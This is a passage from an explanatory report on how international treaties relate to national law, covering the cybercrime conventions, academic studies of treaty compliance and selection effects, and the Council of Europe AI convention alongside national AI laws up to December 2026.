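Ireland signed in February 2002 and had not ratified either. Differences in technical ability explain little of the delay, since Sweden and Japan had far more of it than Albania but ratified later. Many governments wanted to change their laws first, and the police powers were often the difficult part because they needed new rules on surveillance. The American government told the Senate that existing federal law met the convention's requirements, so the United States had national rules before the international ones and spent the five years before ratification on Senate business.

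### A model for countries that did not join

The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026) gives results for four dates from its repeated surveys of the criminal laws of all 193 UN members. The offences count as "largely in place" when a country has specific provisions matching most of those in the convention.

| | January 2013 | January 2018 | February 2020 | December 2025 |
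|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences largely in place | 70 | 93 | 106 | 134 |
| Police powers largely in place | 50 | 74 | 82 | 104 |
| Parties, signatories and invited states | 57 | 71 | 74 | 97 |
| States using the convention as a guide or source | 124 | 142 | 153 | 164 |

The convention had 81 parties at the end of 2025. At least 53 countries outside it had laws that largely matched its offences, a minimum that assumes every party had them too. Growth was fastest in Africa, where the number of countries with the offences rose from six in 2013 to 34, and the number with the police powers rose from five to 27. Some countries copied the convention indirectly, through a 2002 Commonwealth model law that drew on it.

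These figures deserve some caution because the Council of Europe is measuring the success of its own treaty. It counts a country as using the convention as a source if even some provisions of the country's law resemble it in structure or concepts. It cautions that these laws are not necessarily fully in line with the treaty, and that police powers are hard to assess without a closer look. The number of European countries counted as having these powers fell from 39 in 2020 to 37 in 2025, more likely because of reclassification than repeal. Similar wording also shows only where legislators got their text, not that the treaty led them to pass the laws. Online fraud grew everywhere in those years, which gave governments reason enough to do so.

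The survey found that 97 per cent of countries had reformed their laws or begun to by the end of 2025, but in many of them drafts sat for years or were abandoned. Some countries passed laws without the regulations needed to apply them. Some governments were "careful not to adopt laws without the necessary capacities to apply them", which may be why thirty fewer countries have adopted police powers than have adopted offences. A legislature can make hacking a crime with a vote, but a power to seize electronic evidence also needs trained officers, laboratories and judges who understand the warrants.

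The Council of Europe opened an office in Bucharest in 2014 to help with this. According to its annual report (Council of Europe, 2026), the office ran 294 activities in 2025, such as training judges and investigators, and has supported about 2,700 in some 140 countries since it opened. It had 47 staff. Its seven projects had a combined budget of over €34 million in 2024, according to an earlier Council of Europe report. Like the ozone treaty's much larger fund, this money pays for officials' training and legal drafting. The number of countries with matching laws has nearly doubled in roughly the time the office has been open.

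The office gives priority for help with matters other than legislation to countries that have joined the convention or been invited to, so training is also an incentive to join. In a recent example, officials in Kazakhstan worked with the office in November 2024 on the legislation needed to apply the convention in full, according to the Council of Europe's *Octopus Project* (2024). Kazakhstan acceded on 14 October 2026, and the convention will bind it from February 2027, according to the Dutch government's record, *Convention on Cybercrime* (Overheid.nl). Papua New Guinea had become the 82nd party in May, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

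States have been slower to accept a second protocol, open for signature since May 2022, which would let police in one country request subscriber data directly from an internet provider in another. Fifty-two states had signed it by the end of 2025, but only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. Hungary and Costa Rica followed in early 2026, leaving it one short of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Between 30 and 40 countries were changing their laws to match it, which suggests that governments are again changing national law before they ratify.

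### Objections to Budapest

The drafters worked for three years before they published a text in April 2000. The first objections concerned rights, with a coalition of civil liberties groups complaining that the text favoured police over everyone else. The convention defines the police powers in detail and makes them compulsory, but leaves the safeguards largely to each country. Under Article 15, national law must protect human rights "adequately" and respect proportionality, with judicial or other independent supervision "as appropriate".

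Defenders reply that legal systems differ too much for a single rule on warrants, and that Article 15 refers to countries' existing human rights treaties. This argument is strongest in Europe, where people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker for countries outside Europe that join, and for countries that copy the text without joining, because nobody checks whether they also copied Article 15.

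In 2012 the Philippines passed a cybercrime law modelled partly on the convention, which it joined in 2018. The convention did not stop legislators from adding an offence of online libel, which it does not contain. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down several parts of the law, including a power to collect traffic data in real time without a warrant, but let the libel offence stand. A Manila court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of online libel in 2020.

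Other governments objected to who had written the rules. *Comparative analysis*, by the Geneva internet policy observatory Digital Watch, contrasts the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe's members negotiated, with the later UN treaty, which was open to all UN members. A country outside the Council that did not help draft the Budapest Convention can join only if all existing parties agree to invite it, and invitations expire (Council of Europe, 2026). India has never joined. Brazil refused for years, objecting that it had no part in the drafting, but acceded in 2022.

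Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 but objected specifically to Article 32, which lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking its government if a person with lawful authority over the data consents. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job offers, recorded their passwords and copied files from their computers in Russia. Article 32 would not have covered that operation, since the men had not consented, but Russian officials saw both the operation and the access Article 32 allows as foreign police working on Russian territory without permission.

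The critics' point about fairness is reasonable, but it has become less persuasive over time. More than half of the parties are still European, but over thirty are not, and the Council of Europe used the same model, a European treaty open to the rest of the world, for its 2024 convention on artificial intelligence. The objection's more lasting effect was to help Russia win support for a rival treaty.

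### The UN convention, from Hanoi to December 2026

In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a Russian proposal for a global cybercrime treaty. The United States and the EU opposed it, then took part in the talks to limit the damage. Russia wanted the treaty to cover offences such as extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final text is mainly about hacking and fraud, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* (2026) by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet.

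The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024. Most of its offences and police powers follow the Budapest Convention, and it adds crimes such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. Its widest provision requires parties to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison.

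Human rights groups and technology companies fear that governments will use this to pursue critics abroad, since some countries punish dissent or same-sex relations with more than four years in prison. Supporters point to clauses that let a state refuse a request when the act is not a crime under its own law, or when it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions. Those clauses protect people only if the country holding their data is willing to refuse, so they don't help when that country shares the requesting government's views.

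The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists 72 signatories from the two-day ceremony, including the EU and Palestine. The official UN treaty record, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, shows 79 by July 2026. Thirteen more states, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway, signed over four days in September, when leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) counts 96 signatories on 4 December, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members. The United States had not signed. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and accede after that.

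Only three states had ratified: Qatar in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN's 2000 convention on organized crime had the same threshold and reached it in under three years, so a slow start does not mean this one will fail. Many signatories should find ratification fairly easy, because their laws already contain the offences taken from the Budapest Convention. The police powers could take longer, since 89 countries did not have them largely in place at the end of 2025.

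The three ratifications came with exceptions. Qatar does not accept the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images because it says they conflict with Islamic law and national values. Azerbaijan will treat damage to data as a crime only if it causes serious harm. Vietnam declared that the convention is not self-executing and that it will apply the treaty under its own constitution and laws. All three refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. According to Meduza, Russia planned to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026 and also to ratify it with reservations. If later ratifications follow this pattern, the convention could bring national laws closer together in fewer areas than its text suggests.

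Governments have also failed to agree on rules of procedure for the convention's future conference of the parties. A committee met in January 2026 to write them but could not reach consensus on how far non-governmental groups may take part. The disputed points include how long accreditation lasts and whether groups may refer to the situation in a particular country (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). If they may not, they would struggle to report that a government was abusing the convention.

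Some governments want to add crimes to the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Russia's draft protocol covers extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content and the criminal use of AI, and it would preserve other offences that cause substantial harm through computers. China would criminalize deliberately spreading false information with AI, and would make advertising and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Brazil has raised the issue of online violence against women and children.

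The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone drafts new offences. Britain proposes asking whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties already cover the problem. Anjum and Abdalla support this approach and add that the convention is neutral about technology, so it covers fraud whether or not the fraudster used AI. Their argument is harder to apply to harms that no existing offence describes, but neither Russia nor China seems to be proposing a narrow list of such harms.

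Negotiators will meet in January 2027 to consider the protocol. Under Article 62, the conference of the parties cannot consider adopting any protocol until at least sixty states have joined the convention.

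## What studies of many treaties found, 1993 to 2026

Nearly every national law in the cases so far could have a cause other than a treaty, such as a new industry or pressure from foreign markets. One case rarely settles whether a treaty was the cause, so political scientists and lawyers have compared many states and treaties. Since the early 1990s they have argued about why states break treaties and whether the states that keep them would have behaved the same way without the treaties.

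### Why states break treaties

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they join, because they doubted that anyone could count how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that record. They thought the assumption plausible because busy officials tend to follow an existing rule unless someone makes a strong case against it, governments shape treaties to suit their interests before accepting them, and most governments feel some duty to obey the law.

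Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. They blame vague texts, a lack of capacity, and the time economies and societies need to change after a government makes a promise.

The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was vague about where the Soviet Union and the United States could build early-warning radars, allowing them only on the periphery of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some about 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which was much harder to justify. More detail does not always help, because a precise text creates loopholes and may become so complex that only a few experts understand it.

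Their argument about capacity bears more directly on early rules. Any government can obey a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere by not testing, but to keep a promise to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent, it must be able to change what power stations and drivers do. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their yearly use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich countries fail too, as when Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its secret nuclear programme, although both countries had export controls.

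If Chayes and Chayes are right, the best response to a breach is usually advice, money or a clearer rule, and punishment is seldom worthwhile. The ozone fund and the help with drafting chemical weapons laws follow this approach.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but thought this showed little, because states can choose treaties they already know they can keep. They gave the example of a school district that cut its orchestras' rehearsals. Its orchestras might make as few mistakes in concert as those in a district that made no cuts, but this would not show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

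Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the stronger the temptation to cheat. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. As the agreed cut grows, the reward for cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent is sustainable only if each country expects a cheater to face two periods of renewed high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

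The history of arms control and trade gives this some support. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear weapons agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let their arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. When trade negotiators agreed on much deeper cuts to trade barriers in the early 1990s, they also made it harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation. Downs and colleagues also point to breaches that an inability to comply cannot explain. Under a naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan systematically built warships heavier than it announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by nearly 3,000 tons.

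They are less convincing on ozone. They cite economists who thought the Montreal Protocol merely recorded cuts that CFC producers were already willing to make. That may be true of the 1987 text, but not of the complete phase-out the parties agreed to in 1990 and 1992. However, the protocol also restricted trade with non-members, a form of enforcement, so its later success does not show that deep treaties can work without enforcement.

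The dispute is partly about which breaches one has in mind. The Soviet weapons programme and Syria's use of sarin fit the argument of Downs and colleagues, while the slow progress of chemical weapons laws in countries with no chemical plants fits that of Chayes and Chayes. Compliance with the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a mainly European treaty on air pollution, fits neither neatly. The protocol was clearly written and its parties had time to meet their targets, yet those with more political capacity did not comply better. Most parties were fairly well-run states, though, so the protocol's record is weak evidence about countries with no environmental agency.

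David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff studied what governments did inside their own countries in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a collection of case studies. Like Downs and colleagues, they found that compliance was often high because governments had promised only what they expected to deliver. They also found that non-binding agreements sometimes changed behaviour more than binding ones. In 1987, for example, ministers from countries around the North Sea made a political commitment to halve the nutrients and some of the poisons reaching it by 1995. Governments might not have accepted so clear a target in a treaty, for fear of breaching it. Regular reviews of each country's actions also helped, because officials learned what worked and could adjust the commitments.

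### How selection misleads

Apart from the argument that states agree to easy treaties, there is a selection effect in which states join, and it can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose the world has 100 states, and 40 already meet a rule when a treaty adopts it. Those 40 join, along with 10 that do not meet the rule, and no state changes its behavior.

| | States | Met the rule before the treaty | Meet it afterwards |
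|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Non-members | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Afterwards 80 per cent of members comply and no outsider does. A researcher who looked only at the last column would credit the treaty with an increase of 80 percentage points, when it had no effect. If five of the ten members that don't comply had started complying because they joined, the gap would be 90 points, but the treaty's true effect on members would be only 10 points.

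Comparing conduct before and after joining would expose the mistake in this example, but real cases are harder because a new government that wants reform may both change its laws and join the treaty within a few years. Selection can also make a harmless treaty seem to do damage, if governments with bad records join to look better.

### Currency rules and a disagreement over method

The most careful argument about selection concerns Article VIII of the agreement that founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, for example by rationing foreign currency. Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted such payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly records, and countries that had not did so in 76 per cent. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons allowed for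 economic growth, currency reserves and other measurable conditions, and still found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, on up to 133 countries. Among countries that later accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in about the four years before acceptance. This reflected IMF policy, under which staff first pressed a country to remove its restrictions and usually urged it to accept the legal duty only afterwards.

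Von Stein then built a statistical model that estimates which countries accept Article VIII and, separately, how likely accepting and non-accepting countries are to impose restrictions. It allows unmeasured causes of acceptance, such as a government's commitment to open markets, to influence restrictions as well. With that correction, acceptance made restrictions about 13 percentage points less likely in a country's first year without them, and the effect then nearly disappeared. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened countries, admitting those that had already changed.

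Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. A government may also remove restrictions early because it plans to accept the article, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before acceptance. They argued that most of the drop from 27 points came from other modelling choices, such as how von Stein accounted for time. When they reran von Stein's model, correcting for selection reduced the effect only from about 16 points to 13.

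They then used matching, pairing countries about to accept the article with countries that did not accept it but had similar restrictions, income, trade and other characteristics. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 accepting countries, depending on how they filled in missing data. Acceptance reduced the likelihood of restrictions the following year by an estimated 24 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured, which was von Stein's main concern.

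Von Stein had already considered whether governments reform in anticipation, and thought this fit the evidence poorly. Restrictions were least common in the year of acceptance and became more common later, which is odd if governments were protecting a reputation. Countries that eventually accepted the article also had fewer restrictions than others long before accepting it. The article probably had some effect on conduct, though a smaller one than Simmons first estimated. But experts with thirty years of records on a simple and visible rule could not agree on how large its effect was, so there is much more reason to doubt claims about how much a weapons or privacy treaty changed what states do.

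### Human rights promises

Human rights treaties are a harder test, because governments gain little from making other governments keep them. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compiled data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberty and women in parliament for 166 countries over nearly forty years. A simple comparison of countries that had ratified the treaties with those that had not showed small differences in both directions. Lower numbers are better in every row.

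| Treaty | Measure | Ratified | Not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture Convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Limits on civil liberty, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| Convention on the Political Rights of Women | Men in parliament | 91% | 93% |
| African Charter on Human Rights | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 2.65 |

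After accounting for wars, wealth, democracy and other influences, Hathaway found no treaty that was reliably associated with better conduct overall, and several that seemed to be linked to worse conduct. In full democracies, however, ratification tended to accompany better practices. Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty is also a public statement, and if other governments reward the statement and nobody checks the conduct, ratifying can relieve pressure for real reform. Hathaway did not claim to have proved that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may have been more inclined to ratify, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have ratified.

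Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found a similar result for political violence by governments between 1976 and 1999, and called it a "paradox of empty promises". Ratification alone did not help and sometimes preceded worse repression. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six of the main UN human rights treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme two years later. They also found that campaigners could use these promises to put pressure on the governments that made them, and that countries with closer ties to international civil society tended to treat their people better.

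Simmons's book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) develops the more hopeful half of this argument. It argues that a treaty works mainly inside the country that ratifies it, where it can put a reform on the legislature's agenda, give judges a rule to apply, and give campaigners a promise to quote. Spain's Constitutional Court used the privacy convention in roughly this way in 1993. Simmons found the strongest effects in countries between stable democracy and dictatorship, where people could gain from a lawsuit or a protest and had some chance of success.

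In *Justice Lost* (2007), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that treaties mostly made no difference to the most repressive states, even many years after ratification. People in a country who want their government to comply with a treaty need courts and newspapers that the government cannot close. The same problem arose with the Soviet weapons programme.

The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that human rights monitors became stricter over the decades, so a government whose conduct stayed the same could get a worse score. After correcting for this, Fariss found a positive link between ratifying human rights treaties and respecting them. Governments already inclined to respect rights may ratify more often, and the correction does not remove this selection effect, but it weakens the claim that ratification makes abuse worse.

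### The 2022 synthesis

In a 2022 article in the journal *PNAS*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to combine all the statistical evidence on the effects of treaties. Over ten years they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, and found 224 relevant studies. Their main analysis pooled the 82 stronger ones. They had published their plan beforehand, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which made it harder to choose comparisons after seeing the results.

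*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The pooled studies showed no measurable effect from environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime or security treaties. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. The world trade agreement was linked to a fall in child labour, although that was not its purpose.

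The team also compared treaty procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to improve results. Treaties also tended to have smaller effects when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because many governments can agree only on a weaker text. Studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than when they measured from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments influence each other during negotiations, and that this may matter more than the legal steps afterwards.

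Poirier's answer of "Not really" in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* is stronger than the evidence supports. A pooled result near zero can mean that the treaties had no effect or that there were too few good studies to detect one, and the summary allows for both. An average for environmental treaties also hides exceptions, including a large one, the ozone protocol. Statistical studies usually compare members with outsiders, which is impossible once nearly every state has joined, so they can leave out some of the most widely accepted treaties.

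The finding about enforcement fits Downs and colleagues, but selection could account for part of it. Governments may agree to fines and expulsion mainly when they already want what the treaty offers and expect to comply. Adding the same penalties to an unpopular treaty might only keep states from joining. The larger effects at signing have a similar weakness. IMF members complied most in the year they accepted Article VIII and less afterward, so a study that measures from signing may be capturing states when they comply most.

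"Oversight" also covers very different things, from a committee reading a government's report on itself to a chemical weapons inspector counting shells in a bunker. An average across treaties cannot show whether the inspector is worth having.

### From tobacco to pandemics

A treaty can have no detectable effect even when the policies it recommends work. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, adopted in 2003, promotes measures that earlier research had shown to reduce smoking, such as higher taxes and smoke-free public places. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a 2019 study by Hoffman, Poirier and others, tested whether adopting the treaty had changed cigarette consumption. World consumption per adult was already falling before 2003, and it did not fall faster afterwards. In rich countries, consumption was lower than earlier trends predicted, while in poorer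 countries it was higher.

Chayes and Chayes would expect this gap between rich and poor countries if poorer governments lacked the means to apply the rules. Cigarette companies may also have moved their marketing to countries with weaker laws. Either way, the result suggests that a treaty's success depends heavily on national law and the officials who apply it.

*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a comment on sharing vaccines after the COVID-19 pandemic, uses the 2022 synthesis to question treaties without enforcement, but still concludes that a vaccine agreement is essential. World Health Organization members adopted a wider pandemic agreement in May 2025. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* points out that most existing tools for checking countries' readiness for an epidemic are voluntary or rely on governments' self-reports.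 Countries can manipulate the main yearly self-assessment. The article favours combining self-reports with independent review.

That advice goes further than the synthesis supports, because it found no general benefit from oversight. The advice is still reasonable for pandemics, because other governments can hardly decide which countries to help or penalize without knowing which are unprepared.

### The question these studies leave out

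None of these studies tests whether states do better to agree on an international rule for a new technology before or after they regulate it at home. Almost all compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not. They seldom record whether a member already had its own law when it joined, or whether anyone was already doing what the treaty regulates.

Article VIII provides the closest evidence, because the IMF usually wanted countries to reform before it encouraged them to make the legal promise. Countries that followed this order mostly kept the promise, but this shows little about the effect of the order, because the IMF had screened out governments that were not ready. Article VIII is also a poor comparison for a new technology, because removing a currency restriction mainly requires a government to stop doing something its officials understand well, while supervising satellites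 or mines requires it to build an agency for work that nobody in the government may have done.

A direct test of whether the order matters would compare many countries under the same treaty, with similar wealth and industries, some of which legislated before signing and others after. Researchers would need the dates of the laws and of the activity itself, and some measure of what officials did afterwards. Even then, countries that choose to legislate first probably differ from the rest in ways that affect how well they regulate. Few treaties on new technologies predate most national laws, and they do not provide enough countries in comparable positions to separate the effect of the order from the effect of those differences.

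The idea of depth suggests one risk in agreeing early. Before an activity exists, a rule requires almost nothing, so states can accept it without insisting on enforcement. Once companies have invested in the activity, the same rule may require a lot, but the treaty lacks the penalties that would then be useful. Chayes and Chayes acknowledged that a state's incentives may change between negotiating a treaty and having to comply with it. They thought the promise still affects the state's decision, because other states have come to expect compliance.

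## AI rules up to December 2026: what is international, what is national

Governments agreed on principles for AI before almost any of them had a law about it. In May 2019 the OECD's members and a few other countries adopted principles on safe, fair and transparent AI, and UNESCO's members adopted a longer set in November 2021. Neither text is binding. China then wrote the first national rules for AI services, the EU passed the first broad AI law, and after that a binding treaty opened for signature. Rules for seabed mining also began with non-binding principles, followed by national laws and then a binding treaty.

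The dates differ a good deal between governments. The treaty in the right-hand column is the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

| | Main law on advanced AI | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| China | Rules on generative AI services, August 2023 | Not a signatory |
| European Union | AI Act, June 2024 | Signed September 2024, ratified May 2026 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | Not a signatory |
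| United States | No federal law; California's, September 2025 | Signed September 2024 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | Signed February 2025 |
| Switzerland | Draft due in spring 2027 | Signed March 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law | Signed September 2024 |

The governments with large AI industries decided whether to regulate without waiting for a treaty. Only the EU has ratified the AI convention, and it did so after passing its own AI law.

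### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its 46 member states had negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention is meant to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement.

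Under Article 1, each party must "adopt or maintain" appropriate laws or other measures to give effect to the convention, so a state whose law already meets the requirements can join without changing it. The measures must uphold seven principles, including transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest a decision. They must also be able to complain to an authority.

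Article 16 comes closest to the rules in frontier AI laws. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. These measures include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each party must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention defines risk by the effect on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A model that could help someone break into a power grid would count as a risk only because of the harm to the people who depend on the grid. The convention has no technical threshold and does not single out the most capable models. Like the vague wording of the Outer Space Treaty, this approach makes the text durable and leaves the details of supervision to national law.

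Article 26 requires more than most comparable clauses in older treaties. Each party must set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". These nearly match the three parts of domestic capacity. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such clause, and judges had to work out similar duties for states that sponsor seabed mining. But the bodies oversee the convention's obligations only "as given effect by the Parties", so a government that writes a weak law needs only a body that can enforce that law.

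International checks are weak. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the conference will decide. The reports will resemble the yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, except that this treaty itself makes them compulsory. The conference can make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

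### Companies, research and national security

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. American negotiators had pressed for a treaty limited to public bodies, and letting parties choose was the compromise. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

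Critics think the compromise left the duty too unclear. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) argues that this makes the law less predictable, and that the problem is more serious because companies develop and deploy so much AI. The objection is strongest for frontier AI, since companies build nearly all of the leading models. The duty is also weaker than the one in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. Still, the convention requires a state to do something about companies and to say publicly which method it has chosen.

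A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and matters of national defence fall outside it altogether. Opinio Juris calls the national security exemption a blanket one and notes that, according to the convention's explanatory report, it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity. A private laboratory's work for an intelligence agency would therefore be exempt too. Exempt activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions, but each government would judge its own compliance, as each party to the Biological Weapons Convention does with its biodefence work.

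The exemption for research may matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Staff at the leading companies work with stronger models than the ones the companies have released. It is unclear whether a model counts as available for use when only its developer uses it.

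### One ratification out of five

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe meeting in Chișinău, and Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the EU as the only signatory to have ratified it.

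Nobody ratified the convention in 2025, so the websites that say it entered into force that year are wrong. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories after twelve months, and described the five required ratifications as still to come. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified it in the last week of October 2026, it would not have bound anyone before February 2027.

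The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required in total but not towards the three required from member states. None of the EU's 27 members has signed separately, so those three must come from the 19 Council members outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not. The other signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

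Ten of those fifteen have a separate reason to adopt European AI rules. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine are candidates for EU membership, and Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area. If they pass AI laws in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much the convention contributed, as it was with privacy law.

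Most of the world cannot join the convention yet, because only the states that helped to write it may sign. Others can join after it enters into force if the Council of Europe invites them with the agreement of every existing party. India and Brazil objected to similar terms in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime.

### The EU had its law first, and Switzerland is working from the treaty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before formal negotiations on the convention began. Ministers of the Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and the EU's governments gave the Act their final approval four days later. The Act entered into force that August, and the EU signed the convention in September.

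The European Commission (2025) then proposed that the EU join and declare that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act and other existing EU law. The proposed decision, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265*, would make those laws the only means of implementing the convention in the EU. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

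The EU therefore wrote its national rules first, if its law counts as national. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the convention has almost no depth for the EU, because it requires only what the EU was already going to do. If researchers later find that the convention's early members regulate AI more strictly than other states, most of that difference will be a selection effect.

The EU passed its AI Act before every member state had the means to apply it. An EU regulation takes effect in all member states without a national statute, but each government had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. In Germany, Europe's largest economy, the law that does this was before the federal parliament on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). It reached the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, on 10 July, almost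 a year after the deadline (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

Switzerland is the clearest example of a state turning to international AI rules before writing its own. It signed the Council of Europe convention on 27 March 2025 without a general AI law. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council signed Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the authorities were to prepare the necessary legal changes by the end of 2026. According to the Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, these changes mainly concern public bodies. The government wants them to be specific to each sector where possible, with general rules only in areas central to basic rights, such as data protection.

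The schedule has since slipped. The government now plans to put the binding rules out for public consultation in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026). Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that guidelines and voluntary commitments will supplement them. It also reports that officials are listing where public authorities use AI and where the risks lie, which suggests that the government did not know this when it signed.

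If Switzerland passes its law before it ratifies, as Italy did with the privacy convention, the law will come after the treaty's text but before Switzerland is bound by it. That order avoids a commitment that national law can't yet fulfil, but it also means the convention may take years to enter into force, because other signatories that are changing their laws have the same reason to wait.

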